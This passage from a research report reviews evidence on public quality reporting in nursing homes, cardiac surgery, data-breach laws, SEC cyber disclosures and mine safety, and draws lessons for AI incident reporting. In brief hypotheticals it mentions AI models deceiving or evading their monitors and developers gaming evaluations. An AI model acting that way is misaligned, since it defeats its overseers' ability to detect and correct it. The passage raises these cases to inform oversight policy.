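Homes could also improve their published scores by changing which patients were counted. A short-stay patient counts towards a home's scores only after a minimum stay, so a home can exclude a deteriorating patient by sending them back to hospital before then. In *Shipping out instead of shaping up*, Konetzka, Polsky and Werner (2013) studied short-stay patients in skilled nursing facilities across the country from 1999 to 2005. They found that returns to hospital before the cut-off increased after public reporting began, and concluded that homes were sending away higher-risk patients to improve their scores.

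This kind of gaming could improve a score while making care worse, because rehospitalisation is expensive and hard on patients. It also makes the apparent spillover in short-stay care harder to interpret. If the sickest patients leave early, those who remain will look healthier on both reported and unreported clinical measures, even if their care is no better.

Lu found no significant change in residents' average health or in how much their health varied after the pilot began. The two findings are compatible, because a home can send a few short-stay patients back to hospital without noticeably changing the average for all its residents.

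Nursing homes have financial reasons to select residents even without report cards. Hackmann, Pohl and Ziebarth (2023), in *Patient versus Provider Incentives in Long-Term Care*, analysed 551,000 stays and found that homes near full capacity shortened the stays of Medicaid residents to make room for more profitable private payers. A good published score could strengthen that incentive by filling more beds, but the study did not test the effect of reporting.

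#### Harms that homes did not report

Nursing homes supply much of the information behind their own scores. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, checked that information against hospital bills. They identified Medicare patients hospitalized from nursing homes for a serious fall or a severe pressure ulcer, then looked for the same event in the home's own assessment. Their sample covered 13,179 homes from 2011 to 2017.

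The homes reported 60.0% of 98,669 hospital admissions for falls with major injuries and 67.7% of 39,894 for severe pressure ulcers. About 70% of homes reported less than 80% of their falls, and a similar share reported less than 80% of their pressure ulcers.

Underreporting serious falls made nursing homes look safer. The table compares homes that reported fewer than half of these falls with homes that reported at least 80%.

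| | Reported under 50% of falls | Reported 80% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of falls reported | 33.0% | 94.3% |
| Admissions for serious falls per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Published fall measure (lower is better) | 2.63 | 3.71 |
| Star rating for quality measures | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Star rating from inspections | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Registered nurse hours per 100 resident days | 41.7 | 45.6 |

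The two groups had almost the same rate of hospital admissions for serious falls, but the published measure was 29% lower in the homes that reported least. Those homes also scored better on the star rating that relies largely on their own reports, but worse on the one that relies on inspectors.

Sanghavi and Chen's data do not show how much of the under-reporting was deliberate. A home with fewer nurses may simply keep worse records. Homes also did not seem to be generally honest or generally dishonest, because in states where they reported a larger share of their falls, they tended to report a smaller share of their pressure ulcers. The study does not compare reporting before and after the figures were made public, so it cannot show that publishing them caused the omissions. Whatever the cause, a reader who trusted the published fall figures would often have preferred the home with less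 complete records.

AI incident reports have the same weakness, because companies are reporting their own incidents, which would make them look bad. Sanghavi and Chen could measure underreporting only because hospitals keep independent records of serious injuries. No comparable record exists for most incidents inside an AI company, such as a model that evades its monitors during internal use.

#### Extra staff for the inspectors

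Even independent inspectors see a nursing home at an unusual time. Chen and Dillender used daily payroll records for more than 15,000 homes from 2017 to 2019 to study how staffing changed around the yearly inspection. They compared each home's staffing near an inspection with its staffing on more distant days, adjusting for the year, month and day of the week.

Staffing peaked on the day before the inspection ended. Nurses across the home worked a combined 10.2 hours more than usual (8.0%), and nurse assistants worked 6.6 hours more (3.4%). Total staff hours rose 5.9%. Homes also admitted fewer new patients, 9% fewer on the peak day, and sent 4% more patients away temporarily, mostly to hospitals. The day after the inspection, staffing returned to normal or slightly below.

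Inspections are supposed to be unannounced. Chen and Dillender could not determine how far in advance homes knew about them, because the recorded start dates are unreliable. But the temporary discharges peaked before the extra staffing did, which suggests that homes may have had some advance notice. Almost all the additional nursing hours came from existing employees working more. Staffing rose more in for-profit homes, homes with poor earlier ratings and homes in competitive areas.

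Even so, the ratings contained useful information. Comparing death rates between homes would mislead, since sicker patients may end up in different homes from healthier ones. Chen and Dillender therefore used how far each patient lived from the nearest high-rated and low-rated homes. Patients who live closer to a high-rated home are more likely to go there, but their predicted risk of death is no lower. Using 5.6 million cases, Chen and Dillender estimated that going to a home with an above-median inspection rating reduced deaths within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or 5.2% of the average rate.

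So gaming can inflate every home's result without destroying the ranking. The ranking is all a family needs to choose between two homes, but a regulator checking a home against a minimum standard needs to know its usual level of care, which the inspection probably overstates. The ranking is also far from a complete guide to quality, since ratings explained only about 10% of the variation in homes' effects on mortality.

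AI evaluations could go wrong in a similar way if a developer gives a model extra attention before a scheduled assessment and then relaxes. An assessor who saw routine records throughout the year would understand ordinary practice better than one who arrived on an expected date.

### New York's surgical death rates

According to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), in 1989 New York became the first American state to require public reporting of heart surgery results, after administrative data showed large differences in surgical performance. The reports covered coronary artery bypass surgery, in which a surgeon reroutes blood around a blocked artery. Pennsylvania later published similar reports.

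Death rates after bypass surgery in New York fell in the years after reporting began. Supporters of reporting could reasonably attribute the fall to hospitals studying their own results and correcting poor practice. But surgeons, unlike most nursing homes, can greatly change their figures by declining a single patient.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital operates on 800 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 200 who each have a 10% risk. It then starts refusing half of the high-risk patients, who instead receive a less effective treatment with a 15% risk of death.

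| | Operates on everyone | Refuses 100 high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000 | 900 |
| Deaths after surgery | 28 | 18 |
| Published death rate | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Deaths among refused patients | 0 | 15 |
| All deaths | 28 | 33 |

The published death rate falls by more than a quarter although no surgeon has improved and five more people have died.

Reporting systems use risk adjustment, which is meant to prevent this by comparing a hospital's deaths with the number a statistical model predicts for its patients. If the model estimated every patient's risk correctly, refusing the sickest would not improve the hospital's result, because predicted deaths would fall from 28 to 18 along with actual deaths. But suppose the model leaves out part of what makes the high-risk patients ill and puts their risk at 6%. The hospital would then have 1.40 times the predicted deaths if it operated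 on everyone, and 1.29 times if it refused half of the high-risk group. Surgeons therefore still have a reason to refuse patients when an examination shows a risk that the model leaves out.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) weighs this incentive against the benefits of better information. It uses national Medicare data to compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states. It includes patients who were at risk of needing heart surgery but never had an operation, so a hospital could not improve its result in the study by turning people away.

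The report cards made providers more selective about their patients, but they also improved the matching of patients to hospitals. Dranove and colleagues found that, on balance, patients used more medical resources and had worse health outcomes, with the greatest harm among the sickest. According to a University of Bristol summary, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and instead gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover.

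This crowding out is more harmful than the kind in Lu's nursing homes, which appear to have neglected other tasks, because these hospitals withheld the reported treatment itself from people who needed it. If an AI developer's own framework lets it choose its tests, it could do something comparable by avoiding those likely to produce an alarming result, and it would look safer because it had learned less about its models.

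#### How strong is the case against the report cards?

The sickest patients did worse, which counts against the defence that surgeons had merely stopped performing operations with little chance of success. If that were the whole explanation, the patients they refused should have done no worse on other treatments.

The overall effect on mortality is less certain. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, describes the evidence for a rise of about 0.45 percentage points in average mortality as statistically marginal. The data covered 1987 to 1994, and Dranove and colleagues concluded only that the report cards reduced welfare "at least in the short run". Hospitals might need longer to reorganise their surgical teams, and statisticians can improve risk adjustment as more data accumulate. Medicare patients are also older than other heart patients,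 so the reports may have done more good for younger ones.

Report cards seem to change both quality and patient selection only when the public can see them. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) draws this conclusion from Dranove and colleagues' work and a later study by Chen and Meinecke.

The wider research on public reporting has produced mixed findings. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* includes a study of Cleveland, where hospitals also published their results. Mortality there declined, but no faster than in the rest of the state, so a before-and-after comparison would have made reporting look responsible for an improvement that was happening anyway. New York's falling death rate could be misread in the same way unless researchers compare it with trends elsewhere.

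Leivaditis and colleagues, who reviewed research on heart and chest surgery from 2000 to 2026, found evidence of modest improvements in some clinical outcomes and signs that surgeons avoided high-risk cases and became less willing to adopt new techniques. Their narrative review did not formally assess bias or calculate a pooled estimate, so it is better evidence that these effects can occur than of how often they do. They recommend that hospitals and regulators keep public reporting but improve risk adjustment, have clinical experts interpret the results, and put less emphasis on punishment.

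### Why these providers responded

CMS introduced its measures because families could not make much use of lists of citations. A few figures in a common format were easier to compare, and homes could also see exactly which results to improve. AI safety frameworks are currently closer to the lists of citations. They are long, and each is written in a company's own terms, so customers may struggle to tell which of two companies has the better one. If regulators or journalists turned the reports into a simple safety score, companies would probably have more incentive both to improve reported work and to neglect the rest.

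Evidence that customers use health care scores is mixed. Cheng (2023), in *Demand for Quality in the Presence of Information Frictions*, found that California's nursing home residents had very low average demand for quality, although a home one standard deviation better than average had 2% lower risk-adjusted mortality over 90 days. Simple scores seem to help. *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Five-Star Rankings of Nursing Homes* cites an evaluation which found that demand fell for the lowest-rated homes and rose for the highest-rated after CMS introduced star ratings.

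The effect of disclosure also depends on whether customers can go elsewhere. In *Does Information Matter?*, Grabowski and Town (2011) compared the pilot states with the rest of the country, as Lu did, and found that homes facing more competition improved their quality more. Competition increased gaming too. Chen and Dillender found that staffing rose most around inspections in competitive areas.

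Studies differ on whether report cards led patients and referring doctors to avoid heart surgeons with high death rates. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance*, a systematic review of research from 2000 to 2020, includes a New York study in which a higher risk-adjusted death rate reduced a surgeon's odds of being selected by 7% to 8%, and a Pennsylvania study that found no shift in referrals towards surgeons with low mortality. Yet Dranove and colleagues, who studied the two states together, found that providers became more selective about which patients they treated. Concern for their reputation may have been enough to change surgeons' behaviour, whether or not patients went elsewhere.

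Managers must also believe the figures. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* describes a 2004 survey answered by 724 nursing home administrators. Of these, 80% had looked at their home's first report card, and what they did next depended on whether they thought the scores were valid. An AI company's safety staff might react the same way to a reporting format they considered uninformative.

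The effects of disclosure are easier to study in health care than in AI. Deaths and broken bones are common enough to measure, and hospitals record them independently of the nursing home. AI laws focus on catastrophes that may never happen, so two companies could each report no serious incidents for years while running very different risks. Health care researchers can also compare thousands of nursing homes that do similar work, and CMS's staggered launch gave them a comparison group that the rule did not yet cover. A national AI law that took effect for every frontier developer on the same day would leave no such group.

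## Data-breach reporting and spending on security

A data breach is easier to miss than a nursing home resident's broken hip. A thief who copies a company's customer records leaves the originals in place, so the company may never find out. Companies can report only the breaches they detect, and the harder they look, the more they have to report. AI developers are in the same position with most incidents that happen inside the company, so data-breach reporting laws are the closest precedent for AI incident reporting.

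### Who receives the report

American states mostly require companies to tell the people whose data was exposed. California passed the first such law in 2002, and all fifty states had one by 2018, according to *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023). Customers who receive a notice can watch their accounts for fraud, switch to another company or sue.

European law relies more on reports to an authority. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must tell the affected people only if the risk to them is high, as Nieuwesteeg and Faure (2018) explain in *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of the EU Data Breach Notification Obligation*. Fines for failing to report can reach €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher, while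 Virginia's maximum of $150,000 is among the highest in American state laws. A newer European directive, NIS2, requires essential and important organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours, according to *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026).

A company that notifies customers of a data breach risks angering them. A confidential report to an authority mainly helps other companies, which the authority can warn, and it damages the reporting company's reputation only if the news leaks. AI incident reports in California and Illinois are confidential, but most of the evidence on how companies respond to reporting requirements comes from laws that require them to notify customers.

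### A model of prevention and detection

*Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models two identical firms that must report breaches to an authority. Each firm has a budget of 1. It spends x on preventive controls, such as firewalls and tests for weaknesses, and d on detective controls, such as intrusion detection systems and internal audits. It invests the rest in production, where each unit earns r = 1.1.

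In Laube and Böhme's model, a firm that spends x on preventing breaches suffers one with probability β^(−x). If a breach happens, a firm that spends d on detection detects it with probability 1 − λ^(−d). Laube and Böhme set β at 200 and λ at 250. A firm that spends nothing on either is certain to suffer a breach and certain to miss it.

A detected breach costs the firm q₁ = 0.009. A missed one costs q₃ = 0.5, because the intruder has time to take over much of the network. Without a reporting law, the firm's expected profit is

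r(1 − x − d) − β^(−x)·[q₁ + (q₃ − q₁)·λ^(−d)]

The law changes three things. First, reporting a breach costs the firm another q₂ = 0.011 in paperwork and lost reputation. Second, the regulator audits every firm that has not reported a breach, and the auditors find every breach, so a firm that missed or hid one pays q₂ plus a sanction S. Third, the authority passes on what it learns from each firm, which makes the other firm's controls more effective. The costs in square brackets become

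(q₁ + q₂) + (q₃ − q₁ + S)·λ^(−d)

The firm increases each kind of security spending until the last unit saves no more than it would have earned in production. Prevention reduces the whole expected loss, while detection reduces only the second part of it. Let C be the cost of a breach that the firm detects and G the extra cost of missing one. Setting the two savings equal gives

λ^(−d) = C·ln β / [G·(ln λ − ln β)]

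In the model, a firm misses 44% of breaches without a breach-reporting law and 95% with the law and a sanction of 0.01. The firm spends less on detection under the law because every breach now brings a reporting cost that only prevention can avoid.

The table gives Laube and Böhme's spending figures for this scenario and two probabilities derived from their formulas. The last column shows the choices of a "social planner" who maximises the two firms' combined profits and can make them report without audits or sanctions.

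| | No law | Law with a sanction of 0.01 | Social planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention (x) | 0.013 | 0.155 | 0.165 |
| Detection (d) | 0.151 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Total security spending | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.167 |
| Chance of a breach | 93% | 42% | 41% |
| Chance of detecting a breach | 56% | 5% | 1% |

Laube and Böhme conclude that firms under the law invest less in prevention and more in detection than a social planner would choose. Compared with having no law, the law in this scenario raises prevention about twelvefold but crowds out detection, which falls by 94%.

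The planner's choice is also a narrow standard, because it counts only the firms' profits and not harm to customers. The planner chooses reporting only if the authority's advice is useful enough. If the advice is nearly worthless, the firms' choices without a law are already the best available.

A larger sanction increases spending on detection and leaves spending on prevention unchanged. Raising the sanction from 0.01 to 0.05 more than doubles detection spending. Laube and Böhme warn that high sanctions could lead firms to put detection ahead of prevention again, but with their constants the sanction would have to be about 68% of a firm's budget.

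The large shift towards prevention also depends on detection and prevention being almost equally productive. If λ is 400 instead of 250 and the other constants stay the same, a firm spends nothing on prevention with or without the law. Laube and Böhme acknowledge that productivity is notoriously hard to calibrate and that they have no empirical evidence for the assumed benefits of shared information. The model shows that a reporting duty can move money from detection to prevention, but can't predict how much.

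### When it pays not to look

In this model, detection is worth paying for because a missed breach costs the firm 25 times as much as one it detects and reports. But customers often bear much of the harm, so suppose a missed breach costs the firm only 0.015 and the firm reports everything it finds.

| | Cost if detected | Cost if missed | Gain from detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
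| Duty to report, no audits | 0.020 | 0.015 | −0.005 |
| Duty to report, certain audits, sanction of 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.016 |

If a firm must report data breaches but is not audited, it is better off not knowing about them, even if detection is free. It can avoid reporting without lying to the authority by keeping its monitoring weak. Audits reverse this incentive by making it worse for the firm to be unaware of a breach than to report one.

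Some AI incidents would fall into the second row. A model that deceives its monitors for a week without doing visible damage may cost its developer almost nothing unless somebody notices. California's reporting deadline runs only from discovery, so it gives the developer no reason to look for such incidents.

### Punishing companies that did not know

*The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) examines a problem with audits. An auditor who finds an unreported breach cannot tell whether the company hid it or never knew about it, so a penalty for failing to report falls on honest companies as well as dishonest ones.

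In the 2015 workshop version of that paper, Laube and Böhme assume that companies miss 20% of their breaches however much they spend on prevention. A company that knows of a breach can report it at a cost of q₂. If it stays silent, the regulator audits it with probability a, and it then pays q₂ + S. Reporting is the cheaper choice once a(q₂ + S) is at least q₂, so the lowest audit rate that works is

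a = q₂ / (q₂ + S)

Without audits, no sanction can make companies report breaches, because nobody ever imposes it. If the sanction equals the cost of reporting, the regulator has to audit half of all companies. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so a law covering all of them would require about 40,000 audits per period.

A regulator could instead raise the sanction and audit less. If the sanction were nine times the cost of reporting, the regulator would need to audit only 10% of companies, or 8,000 German firms. The average cost to a company that never knew of its breach would stay the same, because a(q₂ + S) still equals q₂, but fewer companies would bear it. A tenth of these companies would each pay ten times the cost of a report, whereas under the smaller sanction half would each pay twice that cost.

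Legislators who set penalties for AI incident reporting face the same trade-off. If they punish only developers that knowingly stay silent, a developer can reduce its risk of punishment by monitoring poorly. Punishing every unreported incident gives all developers a reason to search, but it also punishes those that searched carefully and missed something. Requiring developers to keep records of their monitoring could help auditors distinguish concealed incidents from missed ones, since the records would show if a company had seen an alert and not reported it.

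Laube and Böhme find that enforced breach reporting leaves society better off only if breaches spread easily between firms, reporting is cheap, companies detect most of their breaches, and the authority makes good use of the information it receives. They call such laws questionable until there is evidence that authorities can use this information well.

### Security after the state notification laws

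*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) provides the best-known estimate of the state laws' effects. It used the fact that states adopted their laws in different years and found that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. Companies may have protected data better, but people who received notices may also have protected themselves, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the laws affected security spending.

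*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) measured the age of each company's server software every month, since companies that update late leave known security holes open. The data came from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of websites, along with technical data that usually reveal which version of server software a site was running.

The study compares Californian companies with companies elsewhere before and after California's 2002 law, using a difference-in-differences design. Many companies in other states had Californian customers, so the law could have affected them too. Murciano-Goroff therefore kept only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, grocers and nursing homes, and dropped the states next to California. The main sample has 14,259 companies that used Apache, a free server program whose users had to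 install updates themselves.

| Companies | Estimated effect of the law on the age of server software |
|---|---|
| All Apache users | 0.33 months newer (1.7%) |
| All Apache users, if those that hid their version had the latest one | 0.49 months newer (2.7%) |
| Apache users with more than 250 employees | 1.3 to 1.5 months newer (6.6% to 7.9%) |
| Users of Microsoft's server program | No significant change |

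The Microsoft result is weak evidence of no effect, because the records show only major versions of that program and miss most security updates.

California's law didn't require companies to disclose anything about their server software, so the improvement is a spillover, but a tiny one. In Murciano-Goroff's data from 2005 to 2018, software half as old was associated with about 11% lower odds of being hacked in a given year. Even if newer software caused all of that difference, software that is 1.7% newer would lower the odds by only about 0.3%.

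The timing of the law helps the comparison because it had little to do with how local restaurants ran their websites. California's senate passed the law quickly after hackers broke into a state data centre that held information about the senators. But only one state changed its law, so anything else that affected Californian companies in those years could distort the estimate. The study also can't show whether companies made time for updates by doing less of other security work.

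#### Encryption and the cost of a notice

Many state laws exempt companies from notifying customers if the lost data was encrypted. Miller and Tucker (2011), whose work Murciano-Goroff discusses, found that firms invested more in encryption in states with this exemption. Encryption makes stolen data harder to use but does not keep intruders out. Companies may have favoured it over other measures partly because it meant they did not have to notify customers.

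Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti (2014), in *Public disclosure of data breaches*, model a firm that can spend money on preventing breaches or on limiting the damage afterwards, for instance through call centres, marketing and free credit monitoring for customers. A notification law makes each breach more expensive for the firm, which encourages both kinds of spending. But effective damage control lowers the cost of a breach, which weakens the incentive to prevent one. An AI developer might similarly prepare for press coverage of an incident instead of reducing the chance that one happens.

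#### Did companies invest more, and did breaches fall?

Two studies of the state laws report higher investment. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that firms became more likely to increase spending on cybersecurity and that shareholders demanded a lower return, which suggests they saw less risk. The fall in risk was smaller at firms that had acted before the laws. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* found that investment rose at firms in states with stricter laws and at firms with a higher risk of a breach. The risk of a breach rose at firms that did not invest more. This split resembles the one between high-ranking and low-ranking nursing homes.

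*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* used a difference-in-differences analysis of the laws that states passed from 2003 to 2018 and found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. If the laws had led firms to invest more in security, there should have been fewer breaches.

Breach counts are a poor test, however, because notification laws also change how many breaches become known. Nieuwesteeg's thesis, *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws*, attributes to these laws an increase of at least 50% in American breach notices. If a law cut actual breaches by a quarter and doubled the share that companies reported, the recorded number would still rise by half. Security could therefore improve even if the count stayed level, and AI incident counts will have the same problem.

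Most breaches probably never appear in the counts. Nieuwesteeg found that fewer than 0.05% of American companies reported a breach over eight years, whereas in a British survey 88% of companies said they had experienced data theft in 2009 alone. The figures come from different countries and kinds of data, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain fully. Nieuwesteeg suggests that the American records were incomplete, that some companies did not report breaches because they feared for their reputation, and that others did not know they had been breached.

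Companies may also have less to fear from their customers than legislators assumed. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, found no fall in revenue at 302 stores after a disclosed breach. The study covers only one breach, and lawsuits could still hurt a company whose customers keep shopping. But if managers come to expect such a mild reaction, notices will give them little reason to spend more on security. One security expert whom Nieuwesteeg interviewed similarly argued that the laws reward companies for notifying people and not for improving security.

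### Listed companies since 2023

Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to report serious cyber incidents to investors. They must also describe in each annual report how they manage cyber risks and who is responsible for them. Companies meet this second requirement by writing and filing documents, and it is the nearest existing equivalent of an AI safety framework.

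Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent* describes a study of 3,440 annual reports filed in 2024, which found that companies wrote new material instead of moving old text to a new heading. Writing the disclosures led to more internal documentation and made cyber risks more visible to management, but investors and analysts did not change their behaviour. Because investors did not reward the disclosures, companies had little reason to shift effort towards the security work they described, though the writing may have taken up staff time.

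#### Incidents that companies do not call material

A company must report an incident to the SEC if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company has four business days from the day it decides that the incident is material, as Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) explains. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. A company can therefore gain time by being slow to look or to decide.

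Many companies avoid the mandatory heading, Item 1.05, and report incidents under the voluntary Item 8.01 instead. By May 2026, 29 companies had filed under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, according to Compliance Hub's *SEC cybersecurity 8-K disclosure two-year tracker 2026* (2026). *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) identified incidents from the text of the filings and found that about two-thirds of those reported after the rule took effect were outside Item 1.05. Many of these incidents may well have been minor, and investors still learned of them, but a count of only the mandatory reports would miss most of the incidents that companies disclosed.

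Bell (2026), in *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, found that the rule made companies more likely to file an incident report with the SEC, and so they disclosed breaches much sooner after discovering them. Their first reports were shorter and less specific, though more of them had follow-ups. Share prices reacted more strongly to these filings than to other breach disclosures, even after Bell accounted for the severity of the incidents. In the rule's first year, companies described the material impact of fewer than 10% of the incidents they disclosed, according to IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025). AI developers, who will have 72 hours to report incidents in New York and Illinois, may also send early reports with little detail.

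These studies track filings and share prices rather than security budgets. Mutallimov, Itzhaki and Moore (2026) come closer to measuring spending in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* They matched 338 listed companies that suffered a cyber attack between 2014 and 2025 with similar companies in the same industry, and compared the two groups' accounts from four quarters before the attack became public to four quarters after. Operating and capital spending rose after an attack and stayed higher. After data breaches, companies took on debt to pay for repairs and better systems. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's computers and demand payment, did not lead to comparable investment.

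In contrast, the earlier paper *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that companies held more cash after states passed notification laws, and that companies that suffered breaches reduced their total investment. That total includes much besides security, so a company could cut it while spending more on security.

Both studies show how companies react to a breach, not to a duty to report one. If an AI developer hired more security staff after filing an incident report, the incident alone might explain the hiring. To attribute the hiring to the reporting law, a researcher would need to compare that developer with others that had similar incidents but did not have to report them.

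## Public reporting of mine injuries, workplace violations and pollution

Mine safety shows what publicity can do by itself, because American law made mine owners repeat information that was already public. In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of that year's Dodd-Frank Act, mainly a financial reform law, that requires SEC-registered companies to disclose their mines' serious violations, proposed fines and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. A company must also file a separate notice within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order, which forces miners to leave an area until it is safe.

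The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects the mines, had posted the same records on its website since 2000. But the site ranked about 54,500th among American websites, and a mine's listed owner was often a subsidiary whose parent company was hard to identify. Because companies could copy the records from the site, the SEC expected the rule to cost them little. Any sizeable effect of the rule is therefore more likely to come from increased attention to the records than from the work of reporting them.

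### Safer mines and less coal

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) used a difference-in-differences design and data from 2002 to 2013 to compare 2,726 mines owned by SEC-registered companies with 23,533 other mines. The productivity figure covers only coal mines, from 2006.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the rule |
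|---|---|
| All citations per inspection hour | −11% |
| Serious citations, which the financial reports include | −21% |
| Minor citations, which they leave out | −6% |
| Injuries per hour worked | −13% |
| Coal mined per hour worked | −7% |

The injury figure counts only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept a miner off work for at least a week, because companies can't easily hide these. The published version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), also found that citations, injuries and productivity fell.

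The fall in productivity suggests that mine owners gave up some output for at least part of the extra safety. Christensen and colleagues assume a wage of $25 an hour, a coal price of $50 a ton and output of 4 tons an hour. An hour's work then costs $25 and brings in $200, so labour costs are 12.5% of revenue. A 7.1% fall in output per hour raises labour costs by about 7.1%, or 0.9% of revenue. If wages and coal prices stayed the same, the owners bore this cost. The study did not test whether they passed some of it on to miners or customers. The paper's abstract and a summary, Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mistakenly give 0.9% as the fall in productivity, which was 7.1%.

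The time seems to have come from digging coal and not from other safety work, which matters for whether disclosure crowds out other safety measures. An AI developer could similarly find the time by delaying a release or moving engineers from product work to safety.

Ordinary enforcement has a similar cost in lost output. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) studied coal mines that inspectors had cited for a "flagrant" violation, which carries a fine of up to $220,000. After the citations, injuries fell by 20% and productivity fell by 6%. The lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries.

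#### Violations that stayed out of the financial reports

Christensen and colleagues looked at minor citations to check whether inspectors had started to downgrade serious violations to spare companies the publicity. If they had, minor citations should have risen, but they fell. This is also evidence against crowding out, because companies reduced violations they did not have to disclose in their financial reports. The effect on serious citations was larger, but not by a statistically significant amount.

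Minor violations are a fairly easy test, however, because MSHA still inspects for them and the habits that prevent serious violations often prevent minor ones too. Research into safer mining most resembles long-term alignment research. Christensen and colleagues mention it as another way that companies might respond, but they have no figures for it.

A company could also have improved its record by selling or closing its worst mines. Christensen and colleagues found no increase in sales of the most dangerous mines to private owners, whose records would not appear in a financial report. But companies under the rule became 4% more likely than others to close mines in the worst tenth for injuries.

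#### Outrage or disclosure?

Congress passed the rule after a disaster, so public anger might have pushed listed companies to improve even without it. Christensen and colleagues tested this with an earlier law, the MINER Act of 2006, which also followed a fatal accident and attracted similar press attention, but applied to all mines. Mines owned by listed companies and other mines responded to it in much the same way. Their citations and injuries had also moved in parallel before 2010. In a comparison of mines of similar size and type, the estimated fall in citations shrank to about 8%, while the fall in injuries hardly changed.

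Investors seem to have provided much of the pressure. Before the rule, share prices did not react when MSHA posted an imminent danger order on its website. Afterwards, when companies also had to file a notice, prices fell by an average of 0.7% over five trading days. Over two days, they fell about 2% after a company's first notice and 0.6% after later ones. Mutual funds also sold more of their shares in a company when it filed a notice. Investors were far less interested in companies' descriptions of how they managed cyber risks, perhaps because an imminent danger order is a specific event that an inspector has confirmed. Christensen and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to private companies, which have no share price to protect.

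### Press releases about workplace violations

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces safety rules in most other American workplaces. In 2009 it adopted a common policy of issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the rest. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. One release from that spring described missing guardrails and unsafe wiring at a poultry plant in Georgia, and the local paper ran the story the same day.

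OSHA writes the press releases and companies file nothing, so the policy is not a disclosure mandate. Its effects therefore show only how employers respond to the threat of publicity, without the burden of paperwork.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the cutoff to estimate that response with a regression discontinuity design. It compared what inspectors later found at neighbouring workplaces in the same sector, depending on whether the original fine had been just above or just below the cutoff. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. OSHA did not announce the cutoffs, so employers could not aim to stay just below them.

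According to Johnson's 2017 draft, one press release led to 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a fall of 73%, at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. The effect weakened with distance, to about 36% within 10 kilometres and 30% within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). In the published article, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does, up from a deliberately cautious 40 in the draft.

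The 73% estimate is for releases that OSHA issued. The article's online appendix also gives a simpler comparison between neighbours of workplaces above and below the cutoff, whether or not a release followed. In that comparison, violations fell by 0.43 from an average of 2.29, or 19%, with a standard error of 0.25. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. The estimated effect was about as large two to three years after the fine as in the first six months.

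Employers improved only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research. Johnson's explanation is that workers with bargaining power can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. In the multitask model's terms, publicity raised the reward for reported safety only where someone could penalize the employer for a bad record.

A press release would expose violations, so employers could have reduced violations while neglecting other precautions. But Johnson also found fewer of the inspections that OSHA carries out after a death or another very serious accident. Accidents are a broader test than violations because they are counted whatever their cause. If employers had neglected other precautions badly enough to outweigh their better compliance, accidents should have risen. The same reasoning applies to injuries in mines. Both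 results suggest that safety improved overall, although some precautions may still have suffered, and neither measure would detect an illness that takes twenty years to develop.

### Drinking water and fracking

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to send their customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of drinking-water rules. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They found that larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%. The most severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

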